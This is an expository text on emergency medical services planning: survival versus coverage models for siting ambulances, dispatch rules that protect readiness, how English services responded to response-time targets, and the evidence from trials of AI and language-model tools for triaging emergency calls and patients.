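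Erkut and colleagues show how badly coverage can go wrong with an example of two towns 18 minutes apart, with ten calls from town A for every one from town B. A coverage model with a nine-minute limit would put the base halfway between them, where it covers everyone. If the chance of survival after t minutes is e^(−t), a base in town A produces over 7,000 times as many survivors as the halfway base. They admit that the example is pathological, since under this function almost two-thirds of the remaining patients die every minute. With the Ontario curve, the base in town A still produces about seven times as many survivors.

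In a less extreme case, two equally busy towns are ten minutes apart, the limit is eight minutes, and there is money for one base. One possible site is a junction off the direct road between the towns, eight minutes from each. The others are on that road.

| Site | Minutes to each town | Calls covered | Survival in each town | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction off the road | 8 and 8 | 100% | 5.9% and 5.9% | 5.9% |
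| Halfway along the road | 5 and 5 | 100% | 12.0% and 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Near one town | 2 and 8 | 100% | 23.1% and 5.9% | 14.5% |
| Nearer still | 1 and 9 | 50% | 28.1% and 4.6% | 16.3% |

The last site has half the coverage of the junction but nearly three times as many survivors. A coverage model rejects it and scores the other three equally, so it may well recommend the junction. Much of the loss in survival comes from treating those three sites as equal. A planner who kept the eight-minute limit, but used survival to choose among the sites that meet it, would achieve 14.5% survival.

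### Results from Edmonton

Erkut and colleagues tested the idea with data from Edmonton, Canada, which they divided into 180 places with 16 possible station sites. For each number of stations from 1 to 16, they found the sites that maximized coverage, maximized survival, or minimized average response time, and estimated how many patients would survive under each plan. Maximizing coverage led to up to 7.7% fewer survivors than maximizing survival, and minimizing average response time led to up to 23.5% fewer. In an average, a 20-minute response counts as twice as bad as a 10-minute one, although very few cardiac arrest patients survive either.

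Adding a ninth station to the plan reduced the number of survivors, because the model rearranged the stations to bring distant callers just inside the coverage limit. Thirteen stations covered the whole city, so building more had no benefit under the model.

These large differences come from the simplest models. When the team allowed for random travel times, the survival objective's average advantage over coverage fell to 0.9%. When they allowed for busy ambulances instead, it was 0.6%. With both refinements, the survival objective gave more survivors in 34% of cases and fewer in 25%, and otherwise made no difference. (It can do worse because the method for solving these harder problems does not always find the best plan.)

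Treating travel times as random helps because it replaces the sharp cutoff at the time limit with a gradual decline. An ambulance that usually takes seven minutes will sometimes take nine, but one that usually takes three hardly ever will. The chance of arriving within the limit therefore falls gradually with distance, much as survival does. A service that already plans with a realistic coverage model may gain little by switching to a survival model, though it would still get an estimate of how many lives a new station might save.

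### Patients who are not in cardiac arrest

Researchers have good survival curves for cardiac arrest and little else, but few callers are in cardiac arrest. In Calgary in 2004, cardiac arrests and other heart problems, excluding chest pain, made up 598 of 14,152 top-priority calls, or about 4%. In the Edmonton study, Erkut and colleagues assumed that survival in every urgent case depends on response time as it does in cardiac arrest. Their totals can help compare plans, but they don't forecast how many people would live.

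Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento (2026) review the evidence in *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* and report that, for many emergencies other than cardiac arrest, studies have often found no significant link between response time and survival. If response time makes little difference to these patients' survival, few of them will die because ambulance planning centers on cardiac arrest. But a person with a broken hip is in pain until the ambulance comes, and a survival objective gives that no weight. Erkut and colleagues point out that coverage has a similar weakness, because the usual time limits also came from research on cardiac arrest.

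A more satisfactory answer is to include several kinds of patient in the objective. Knight, Harper and Smith (2012), in *Ambulance allocation for maximal survival with heterogeneous outcome measures*, proposed a model that gives each class of patient its own survival function. McCormack and Coates (2015), in *A simulation model to enable the optimization of ambulance fleet allocation*, applied a similar idea to London. Their program maximizes

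(2 × cardiac arrest survivors + other life-threatening calls reached within 8 minutes) / (2 × cardiac arrests + other life-threatening calls)

One extra cardiac arrest survivor therefore counts as much as two other patients reached within eight minutes. Planners can see this weighting, even if they disagree with it.

McCormack and Coates simulated London's ambulances with almost a million real calls from one year and used a program to redistribute vehicles among eight of the city's seventy stations. In the simulation, new plans for three one-hour periods of the week meant that nine more cardiac arrest patients survived a year and ambulances reached 72 more of the other life-threatening calls within eight minutes, without any extra vehicles.

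In another period, early on Tuesday mornings, ambulances following the best-scoring plan reached 19 more life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but 0.7 fewer cardiac arrest patients survived. The objective does not measure how much those 19 patients gained from the faster response, so it cannot show whether the plan is an improvement.

The Tuesday plan raised the score by 1.3 percentage points on Tuesdays but only 0.3 at the same hour on Wednesdays. McCormack and Coates conclude that each weekday needs its own plan. The difference could also arise because the program partly fitted the plan to chance patterns in one year's Tuesday calls. If so, the plan would bring a smaller benefit in a new year, even on Tuesdays.

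The choice of survival curve also matters more in a mixed objective, which includes other patients, because halving the cardiac arrest curve halves the weight on cardiac arrests. Erkut and colleagues found the same best sites with three curves and concluded that the exact shape was not very important. But one of their curves was another divided by two, and halving every patient's chance of survival cannot change which site is best.

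McCormack and Coates used a curve that gives a 30% chance of survival after eight minutes, five times the chance on the Ontario curve. Their curve matches a formula from Tucson and King County, in the United States, with the delay before CPR set to zero. That formula covers only patients whose heart rhythm a shock can correct, whereas the Ontario data included everyone ambulance crews treated for cardiac arrest.

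*On the optimisation of heterogeneous ambulance fleet allocations* (Palmer, Tuson and colleagues, 2025) further develops survival-based planning for fleets with different types of vehicle.

### Total survivors and equal access

A plan that saves the most people overall can leave some people with little chance of survival. In the example of the two equally busy towns, moving the base from the halfway point to one minute from the first town raises average survival from 12.0% to 16.3%, but lowers survival in the other town from 12.0% to 4.6%.

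Coverage models can be just as unequal, because they favour places with many calls. Chanta (2011), in *Improving Quality of Service in EMS Systems by Reducing Disparities*, applied one to a semi-rural American county and found that it left most rural zones uncovered.

One measure of this inequality, called envy, adds up how much worse off each zone is than the zones with better service. Another, the Gini coefficient, expresses such differences relative to the average. Both are zero for the junction and the halfway point in the table, because either site gives the two towns equal survival. But survival is twice as high with the base at the halfway point, so a planner who minimized inequality alone could choose the junction and leave both towns worse off. A planner who instead maximized survival in the worst-served town would choose the halfway point.

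Chanta instead combines coverage with a fairness goal, such as minimizing the number of uncovered rural zones or the longest distance from an uncovered zone to its nearest station. The program lists the plans in which neither goal can be improved without worsening the other, and officials choose among them.

Deciding how much coverage to give up for fairness requires a value judgment. Felder and Brinkmann, whose work Erkut and colleagues discuss, note that equal access also values lives unequally, because saving a life usually costs more where few people live. Suppose one more ambulance would save four people a year in a city or one in a remote district. Sending it to the remote district gives a life there four times the weight of a life in the city. People in that district could reply that they help pay for the service too, and that if only the total number of lives saved mattered, they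 would have the lowest priority for every new ambulance.

Many services compromise by setting different response-time targets for different areas. Common North American standards are to reach 90% of calls within 9 minutes in cities, 15 minutes in rural areas and 30 minutes in the wilderness. These standards guarantee everyone some level of service, but they do not aim for equal access.

Efficiency and fairness sometimes lead to the same plan. *Locating helicopter ambulance bases in Iceland* (Gunnarsson, Björnsdóttir and colleagues, 2023) compared a model that maximizes coverage within a response-time limit with one that also tries to shorten response times for people outside that limit. Across 18 combinations of conditions, with one to three bases and limits of 45, 60 or 75 minutes, the two models chose the same bases 11 times. One reason is that covering more people is also a good way to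 reduce long waits. When the results differed, the fairer model sometimes moved a base away from the capital. With a single base and a 45-minute limit, for example, the coverage model chose Reykjavík, where most of the demand is, and the fairer model chose Flúðir, further east.

With two bases and a 60-minute limit, both models selected Húsafell and Grímsstaðir, which would cover 97% of incidents. But Grímsstaðir is a farm settlement with a very harsh climate and no suitable infrastructure, and moving the existing base out of Reykjavík would be expensive. Gunnarsson and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the Reykjavík base and adding one in either Akureyri, for 94.2% coverage, or Egilsstaðir, for 88.5%.

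Those two options differ by about 330 top-priority incidents a year. Far fewer would need a helicopter, since road ambulances handled 97% of all such incidents in the study. Akureyri also has a hospital and the country's air ambulance planes, while people in the east have little advanced emergency care nearby. The coverage figures don't reflect this gap in care, but it is a reason to take Egilsstaðir seriously despite its lower score.

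### Sending the nearest ambulance or protecting readiness

Sending the nearest available ambulance is best for the current patient if the crew and vehicle are suitable, but it can leave the service less ready for later calls.

Suppose someone with a minor injury is 6 minutes from an ambulance in a city and 10 minutes from one in a village. During the next hour, there is a 30% chance of a high-priority call in the city and a 5% chance of one in the village. If the local ambulance is away, the other one takes 12 minutes longer to get there. Guigues and colleagues count each minute of waiting four times for high-priority patients, and with that weight the costs are:

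| Ambulance sent | Current patient | Expected cost to the next patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 6 | 4 × 0.30 × 12 = 14.4 | 20.4 |
| Village | 10 | 4 × 0.05 × 12 = 2.4 | 12.4 |

The dispatcher should send the village ambulance. If the current patient were also high priority, that patient's minutes would count four times too. The totals would then be 38.4 for the city ambulance and 42.4 for the village ambulance, so the city ambulance, which is nearest, would be the right choice.

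Dispatchers cannot do this calculation for every ambulance and district while a caller waits, so researchers have looked for simpler measures of readiness. A measure Andersson and Värbrand proposed in 2007 adds up the ambulances available to each zone, giving nearby ones more weight, and divides by the zone's demand. Their dispatch rule sends the nearest ambulance to the most urgent calls. For other calls, it sends the ambulance whose departure reduces readiness least in the worst-prepared zone. Lee later showed that this rule can perform worse than always sending the nearest ambulance, and revised it to give more weight to the travel time to the current patient.

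Jagtenberg, Bhulai and Van der Mei measured readiness by expected coverage. Among the ambulances that can reach the patient within the time limit, their rule sends the one whose departure reduces coverage least. In simulations, far fewer ambulances arrived late than under the nearest-vehicle rule, but the average response time was much longer. A patient two minutes from one ambulance might wait seven minutes for another, because the coverage objective counts all arrivals within the limit equally, which also causes problems in planning.

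Guigues and colleagues propose a more detailed measure. Their program calculates in advance how often each station would run out of ambulances if it had one, two, three or more of each type, and how much harm those shortages would do. When a call arrives, the program weighs the response to the current patient against the loss of readiness. It can also recommend leaving a minor case in the queue to keep an ambulance free. With 16 ambulances, the advance calculation took four days, but each decision then averaged about four milliseconds. The team's earlier method, described in *Optimization-based Operation of an Ambulance Fleet* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2022), simulated possible future calls for each decision, which could take a few seconds.

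The 2026 study compared the new method with nine published policies, including the nearest-vehicle rule, in simulations based on two years of calls in Rio de Janeiro. In most cases, the new method had the lowest average cost, and its response times were among the shortest. It did less well when ambulances were scarce. Its readiness measure treats each station separately, but in an overstretched service, stations constantly have to cover for one another.

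Guigues and colleagues defined the cost used in this comparison themselves, and their method was built to minimize it. Most of the other policies are designed for different goals, such as short response times or high coverage, so the ranking partly reflects the choice of measure. The cost also includes a penalty of 6,000 seconds for sending a basic ambulance to a patient who should preferably get an advanced one. For a high-priority patient, whose waiting time counts four times, an advanced ambulance can therefore arrive up to 25 minutes after a basic one and still score better. That would be disastrous in a cardiac arrest, where, as the team notes, speed matters more than advanced skills. The team offers its numbers as examples, not as guidelines for dispatchers. A service that wanted to use the method would have to choose its own penalties for each kind of emergency.

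### How services responded to targets

Ambulance services also have to satisfy the people who judge their performance. In the early 2000s, all four countries of the United Kingdom adopted the same target of reaching 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) compared the results in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*. Only England included the target in public star ratings, under which a service could be named as failing and its chief executive could be fired. England met the target, and the other countries missed it by a wide margin. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that measuring performance has an effect when poor results damage an organization's reputation.

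The threat also gave services a reason to make their recorded times look better without responding faster. According to Zenopa's *Ambulance trusts ‘fail to meet response times’* (2006), a trade news report, the Department of Health audited 31 English ambulance services and found that six had misreported their times. Some had not started the clock when the emergency call came in, and others had not synchronized paramedics' clocks. England's lead over the other countries may therefore have come partly from how its times were recorded, though the audit does not show how much.

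Recorded times can reveal some kinds of manipulation. Without pressure from a target, about as many ambulances should arrive in the ten seconds before the eight-minute mark as in the ten seconds after it. A large excess just before the mark suggests that staff adjusted the times. But this check would miss a service that started every clock a minute late, because that shifts all the times equally.

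A service could also meet the target with accurate records and still fail its patients, because any vehicle stopped the eight-minute clock, even a motorbike sent to someone who needed to go to hospital. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that one in four patients who needed hospital treatment had a hidden wait because the first vehicle could not take them there. Sending a paramedic on a motorbike was often good medicine, since the paramedic can restart a heart, but it might stop the clock without much helping a stroke patient who needed a hospital.

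A second target was meant to limit this wait. For the most serious calls, a vehicle that could carry the patient had to arrive within 19 minutes in 95% of cases, according to the National Audit Office's *NHS Ambulance Services* (2017). But a service could still meet the eight-minute target by sending a motorbike first and the ambulance later.

Percentages can also mislead when the number of calls changes. Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times speeding downhill* shows that English services reached 77.3% of top-priority calls within eight minutes in July 2012 and 68.9% in July 2014. The number of these calls rose from about 223,000 to 262,000 a month, so services reached about 8,500 more patients within eight minutes in July 2014, even though the percentage was lower. A service can also raise its percentage by giving fewer hard-to-reach calls top priority, and Public Finance notes that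 staff decided how to classify calls.

England has since replaced the eight-minute target with targets for average response time. The Health Foundation, a British charity, lists these as 7 minutes for Category 1 calls and 18 minutes for Category 2. Each extra minute now raises a service's average, whereas under the old target a service gained nothing on that measure by hurrying to a call once eight minutes had passed.

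But average response time is also a proxy, and in Edmonton it was a worse guide to cardiac arrest survival than coverage. In the example of the two towns, every site on the road between them has the same average response time, five minutes, but average survival ranges from 12.0% at the halfway point to 16.3% one minute from either town, and would be higher still in the town itself. England's choice may be sound, since a good performance measure must also be hard to manipulate and services can still plan for survival, but a planner should not simply minimize the published average.

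English services have struggled to meet the new standards. The Health Foundation reports that the average Category 2 response time was almost 22 minutes in 2018/19 and more than 41 minutes in 2021/22. In January 2025, it was 36 minutes, twice the standard, according to the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives' *National Ambulance Data to January 2025* (2025). An average of 36 minutes could mean that everyone waited about that long, or that half the patients waited 6 minutes and the other half 66. To know how many patients it is failing, a service also has to look at the longest waits.

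## Ranking emergency calls and patients by urgency

Before a dispatcher can choose an ambulance, someone has to judge how urgent the call is. If a call-taker mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, the patient may wait an hour, even in a service that meets its response-time targets.

### From answers to a priority

Call-takers usually work through scripted questions. In the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland, for example, a nurse answers the call, and a rule-based program structures the interview and turns the answers into a priority. Priority 1 brings an ambulance with lights and sirens, and priority 2 brings one without. The program refers other callers to other kinds of care. Hospitals use similar scales. *Evaluating Large Language Model-Assisted Emergency Triage* describes the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1, an immediate threat to life, to level 5, a minor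 illness or injury. The criteria leave room for interpretation, so two nurses may rate the same patient differently.

A learned model, fitted to the records of past patients, replaces some of these rules with an estimate of each new patient's risk. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three American emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. It uses details such as age, vital signs and the main complaint to estimate three probabilities: that the patient will need intensive care or die in hospital, that they will need emergency surgery, and that they will be admitted. The tool recommends level 1 or 2 if either of the first two probabilities reaches a cut-off. Otherwise, it uses cut-offs on the probability of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5.

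Hospital admission is an imperfect proxy for urgency. A hospital may admit a frail patient mainly because nobody can look after them at home. Someone with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and go home the same day.

### Two kinds of error

Under-triage means ranking a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means ranking it as more urgent. Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that a method identifies, so a sensitivity of 85% means that it under-triages 15% of them. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it does not flag as emergencies.

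Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, compared Copenhagen's dispatchers with a model run on the same 169,049 emergency calls, of which 1,110 concerned a cardiac arrest.

| | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Share of alarms that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

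When an emergency is rare, even a very specific method produces mostly false alarms. Almost 168,000 of the calls were not cardiac arrests, so the small difference in specificity has a large effect on the number of false alarms. A false alarm rate of 2.6% produces about 4,400, compared with about 700 at the dispatchers' rate of 0.4%.

The same result can also give two very different over-triage rates. The model's false alarms were 2.6% of all calls that were not cardiac arrests, but 82% of all its alarms. Researchers use both definitions, so rates from different studies can be compared only if they were calculated the same way.

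### Deriving the cut-off

Lowering the cut-off catches more emergencies and causes more false alarms. The best place for it depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a call is an emergency, C_under the harm of missing one, and C_over the cost of a needless urgent response. Not responding urgently has an expected cost of p × C_under, and responding urgently has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_over. The service should therefore respond urgently when

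p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over, or p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If a missed emergency counts as 20 times worse than a needless response, the cut-off for sending a crew is a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, that the emergency is real. Among calls right at the cut-off, crews will make 20 needless journeys for every real emergency. A service that finds this unacceptable considers a missed emergency less than 20 times as bad as a needless response.

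The formula also works in reverse. A cut-off of 10% implies that a missed emergency is 9 times as bad as a needless response, and a cut-off of 1% implies that it is 99 times as bad. A designer who picks a cut-off only to keep the number of alerts manageable still sets this ratio implicitly.

This only works if p is a real probability, and a model's score often is not. *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* tested a model on calls from 2025, about 24% of which were critical. Judging by the calibration figures, a score of 50% meant an actual risk of about 22%. As probabilities, the scores were slightly less accurate than giving every caller the average risk. But they still put the calls in a useful order, since the 20% of calls with the highest scores included 52% of the critical cases. A dispatcher could use such a model to sort a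 queue, but would send far too many ambulances by applying a 5% cut-off to its raw scores.

Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed 18 studies published since 2021. Eleven of the studies developed a model, but none of these assessed the model's calibration or tested it on independent data from elsewhere.

### Why a busy night needs a different cut-off

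The formula leaves out the loss of readiness, which every response causes whether or not the call turns out to be an emergency. If this loss costs other callers L on average, the service should respond urgently only when

p > (C_over + L) / (C_over + C_under)

If a needless response has a harm of 1 and a missed emergency has a harm of 20, the cut-off stays at about 5% on a quiet night, when L is close to zero. On New Year's Eve, sending an ambulance might create a 20% chance that another emergency has to wait. If that delay does half as much harm as missing the emergency altogether, L is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the cut-off rises to 3/21, or about 14%.

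A caller with an 8% chance of being in serious danger should therefore get an urgent response on the quiet night but not on New Year's Eve. Keeping the 5% cut-off on New Year's Eve would cause more expected harm to other callers than it prevented for this one. The difference may still seem unfair to the caller, whose condition is the same on both nights. A fixed cut-off is easier to explain and audit, but it suits only one level of demand.

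### The Copenhagen trial

Between September 2018 and December 2019, Blomberg and colleagues tested whether the Copenhagen model helped dispatchers recognize cardiac arrests. A dispatcher who recognizes one can tell the caller how to start CPR. The model converted speech to text and updated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a cut-off, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or withheld it.

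The system randomized 5,242 calls. The researchers then excluded false alerts and other calls, such as those in which someone had already started CPR, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognized the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

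None of the differences was statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a gain of a few percentage points in recognition, but it showed no sign that the alerts made dispatchers faster.

The model was about as sensitive in live use (85.0%) as in an earlier study of recorded calls (84.1%). But the alerts had little room to improve recognition, because dispatchers who saw no alert still recognized nine out of ten of the arrests that the model had flagged. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, and the alerts could have added only 9.5 points even if dispatchers had followed every one.

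The alerts also came only slightly before dispatchers recognized the arrest, by an average of 20 seconds when the alerts were shown and 22 seconds when they were hidden.

Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result largely to dispatchers not complying with the alerts, and write that they should have trained the dispatchers better. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* adds that the tool gave no reasons for its predictions. But the dispatchers' caution may also have been reasonable. If they had obeyed every alert, including those hidden from them, they would have recognized 54 more arrests and sent a full cardiac arrest team to 1,519 more calls that did not need one. About 3.4% of the alerts that dispatchers would otherwise have discounted were therefore real. That is below the cut-off if a missed arrest is 20 times as bad as a needless full response, and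 obeying every alert becomes worthwhile only if the ratio is at least 28 to 1.

Whether it is that bad depends on how much recognition helps patients. If it raised a patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points, the 54 extra recognitions would save about five lives, or one for every 280 additional full responses. Those responses would have increased urgent ambulance journeys by 2.7%, which a service with spare vehicles could probably handle.

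The trial also points to a larger gap later in the call. Dispatchers who saw the alerts recognized 93% of the arrests but gave CPR instructions in only 65% of them. Some callers could not reach the patient, but better recognition will not help much if dispatchers do not then give instructions. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes a program for this step, though the researchers compared it with dispatchers on only 12 real calls. Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?* describes a Canadian study in which call-takers will alternate between periods with and without AI support for recognizing cardiac arrest. The study will measure survival as well as recognition.

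### Choosing among patients who are already waiting

When every ambulance is busy, the dispatcher has to decide who gets the next one, and a cut-off doesn't help. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues tested a model for this situation in Uppsala and Västmanland between 2021 and 2024 (*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, 2026). When an ambulance became free and at least two priority 2 patients were waiting, the dispatcher selected those patients on the screen. In a random half of cases, the software then marked the one with the highest risk score.

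The score combined the probabilities of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| The ambulance crew's first examination finds something abnormal | 4 |
| The crew drives to hospital with lights and sirens | 2 |
| The crew gives treatment or alerts the hospital | 1 |
| The hospital admits the patient within 72 hours, or the patient dies within 30 days | 1 |

The score gives a death the same weight as an admission, and an abnormal first examination four times as much weight as either. The researchers chose these weights to make the score resemble the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a widely used measure based on vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. They then used NEWS to judge the results.

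Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest NEWS value in 68.3% of cases with the model's advice and 62.5% without it, a modest gain of about one more correct choice in every 17 cases. Without the advice, they did only slightly better than choosing at random, which would have been right 55.7% of the time because ties counted as correct.

The evidence for the model is thin. The researchers stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500, and the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). They note that filling in the missing vital signs with a different set of random numbers could make it non-significant. NEWS may also favour the model, because the researchers tuned the model's weights to resemble NEWS.

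Dispatchers chose the patient the model recommended in 81% of cases when they saw its advice and in 54% when they did not. They may have been more willing to follow it than their colleagues in Copenhagen because it required nothing extra of them. They had asked for the advice, and one of the patients was going to get the ambulance anyway. If they had always followed it, they would have been right in 72.2% of cases. The screen also showed the model's confidence. High-confidence recommendations were more accurate than low-confidence ones (78.5% compared with 67.4%), but dispatchers followed both about equally often.

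These are the only two randomized trials among the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed. They rated one at high risk of bias and had some concerns about the other.

### Sending callers to a nurse instead

The use of AI in emergency call centers has spread much faster than trials of it. In a survey of 740 people who work in emergency communications, Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of American 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI. Respondents thought centers should start by using it for routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

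Seattle's fire department also uses software from Corti, the Danish company whose software Copenhagen tested. Since December 2023, the program has monitored all 911 medical calls. Beekman (2026) reports in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that it prompts dispatchers to transfer callers with apparently minor problems to a nurse line. Dispatchers can ignore the prompts without penalty. Unlike the Copenhagen model, which was meant to reduce under-triage, the prompts are meant to reduce over-triage, so a mistaken one can leave a seriously ill caller without an ambulance.

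Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32% after the prompts began. This shows that dispatchers respond to the prompts, but not that the additional callers were safe to transfer. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent in using the nurse line, but they did not. He still considers the system validated and wants to extend it to more serious calls.

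The department had no figures on whether callers were better or worse off. The city does not track how long ambulances ordered by nurses take to arrive. In 2022, before the prompts began, Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a dispatcher transferred her call, and was later found dead at home. Without records of such waits, nobody can calculate the under-triage rate. Later in 2026, fire officials told a city council committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the program, according to Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*.

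### Triage in emergency departments

Levin and colleagues studied three American departments that introduced their tool. The share of patients rated as low-urgency (levels 4 and 5) rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. These patients can often go to a fast track where they don't need a bed, and the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other changes, Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits.

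This is encouraging if the tool assigned lower urgency to patients whom nurses had previously over-triaged. But stays could also get shorter if it under-triaged seriously ill patients, so length of stay alone cannot show that the change was safe. The study compares periods before and after the tool was introduced, with no randomized control group, and several of its authors work for the group of companies that sells the tool. Hospitals also have a financial reason to prefer a high cut-off. Levin and colleagues estimate that the departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million over 180 days, or by $0.9 million with costs counted differently.

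*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) makes a much stronger claim, based on 18,000 adults at an Istanbul hospital who were randomized to an AI-supported system or one of two conventional scales. It reports that the AI-supported system cut the odds of dying in the department by 61% and the complication rate from 10.25% to 4.42% compared with the Manchester Triage System, one of the conventional scales.

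The narrow margin of error around the mortality result implies more than 300 deaths among the roughly 6,000 patients in the Manchester group, or over 5%. In most emergency departments, well under 1% of patients die before leaving. Either these patients were unusually ill or something is wrong with the figures. If the result were right, few changes in emergency medicine would save more lives, but other hospitals should repeat the trial before anyone relies on it.

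Models can also predict admissions, which helps a hospital prepare beds. Epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) summarizes a comparison across 46,912 visits to six departments in New York's Mount Sinai system. Triage nurses identified 64.8% of the patients whom the hospitals later admitted, and the model identified 70.8%. The model was also more accurate overall, at 85.4% compared with 81.6%, and adding the nurses' predictions to it did not help. These results are good evidence that a model can forecast demand for beds, but weaker evidence that it can determine whom to treat first, since a patient can need admission without needing urgent treatment.

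### Language models that judge urgency

General-purpose language models can rate urgency from a written description without being trained on a particular hospital's records. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice directly to the public. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that researchers at Mount Sinai wrote 60 patient scenarios and had three doctors judge each one. The researchers then varied details such as the patient's gender and what relatives said.

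Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports on 960 ChatGPT responses. ChatGPT recognized classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but under-triaged 52% of all emergencies, including some patients whose breathing was beginning to fail. It also misjudged 35% of the non-urgent scenarios. In scenarios where the symptoms were played down, the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high, which would raise a 10% chance of such advice to 57%. This is a serious weakness because real callers and their relatives often play down symptoms. However, the researchers built the scenarios as a stress test, so the overall error rate partly reflects how many difficult cases they included.

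Results on real patients are mixed. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven language models' urgency ratings with doctors' ratings of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best two, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the same urgency level as the doctors 61.7% of the time, and the fast version of ChatGPT-5 did much worse. Doctors disagree with one another, so some mismatches may have been the doctors' mistakes. All seven models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

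Comparing two patients avoids having to decide where one urgency level ends and the next begins. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, a small and cheap model, pairs of notes drawn from 228,104 children's visits. It picked the more urgent child 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It did better when the difference in urgency was larger, so its mistakes were concentrated in pairs where choosing the wrong child usually matters less.

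Tools for primary care, some of which use older methods, have lower reported error rates than ChatGPT Health. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews studies in which under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by a tool. The 2% figure may be low partly because it includes only potentially harmful errors. Correct advice also helps only patients who follow it, and in one study 53% of the people whom the tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

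### Different error rates for different patients

A model can have a low error rate overall and still miss many emergencies in one group of patients. The ChatGPT Health study found no significant effect of race or gender, though with 960 responses it could have missed small effects. Spangler and colleagues found that neither age nor sex helped predict a patient's NEWS value once the risk score was known, so the score did not systematically underrate women or older people.

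That check is useful, but it cannot rule out unequal under-triage. Suppose that 2% of callers in each of two groups have an emergency, and the software flags anyone whose estimated risk is above 5%. In the first group, it transcribes speech well. It gives a tenth of the callers a risk of 16% and the rest a risk of 0.44%, so the flagged callers include 80% of the emergencies. In the second group, callers have an accent that the software transcribes badly, so it cannot distinguish between them and gives everyone a risk of 2%. The average risk is correct in both groups, but the software misses 20% of the emergencies in the first group and all of them in the second.

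According to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), a 2019 memo warned Seattle that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, but nobody had addressed this before the fire department started using the prompts on live calls. To test for such bias, the city would have to start recording what happens to callers whom dispatchers send to the nurse line, then count the missed emergencies separately for each group.

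## Choosing whom to treat first when help is short

An urgency rating describes one patient. When forty people are hurt and five ambulances arrive, rescuers also need to know how much waiting would harm each patient, because taking one patient makes the others wait longer.

### START and what it leaves out

Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment (START) is the most widely used method for mass casualties in the United States. A hospital and a fire department in California developed it in 1983. Responders first ask everyone who can walk to move to a separate area and class them as "minor". Anyone who does not breathe even after a responder opens their airway is classed as dead or "expectant", meaning beyond help. The rest are "immediate" if they breathe more than 30 times a minute, if colour takes more than two seconds to return to a pressed fingernail, or if they cannot follow a simple command.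 Everyone else is "delayed". Ambulances take all the immediate patients first, then the delayed, then the minor.

Responders apply these checks fairly accurately. In exercises with 1,090 simulated casualties, they put 83.6% in the right category, over-triaged 12.6% and under-triaged 3.7%, according to *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*.

The main weakness is that the order of transport stays the same regardless of the number of casualties or teams that have come to help. Suppose one team can treat one patient at a time. The urgent patient has a 0.3 chance of surviving if treated first and 0.1 if treated second. The less urgent patient has a 0.9 chance if treated first and 0.5 if treated second.

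| Order | Urgent patient | Less urgent patient | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent first | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Less urgent first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

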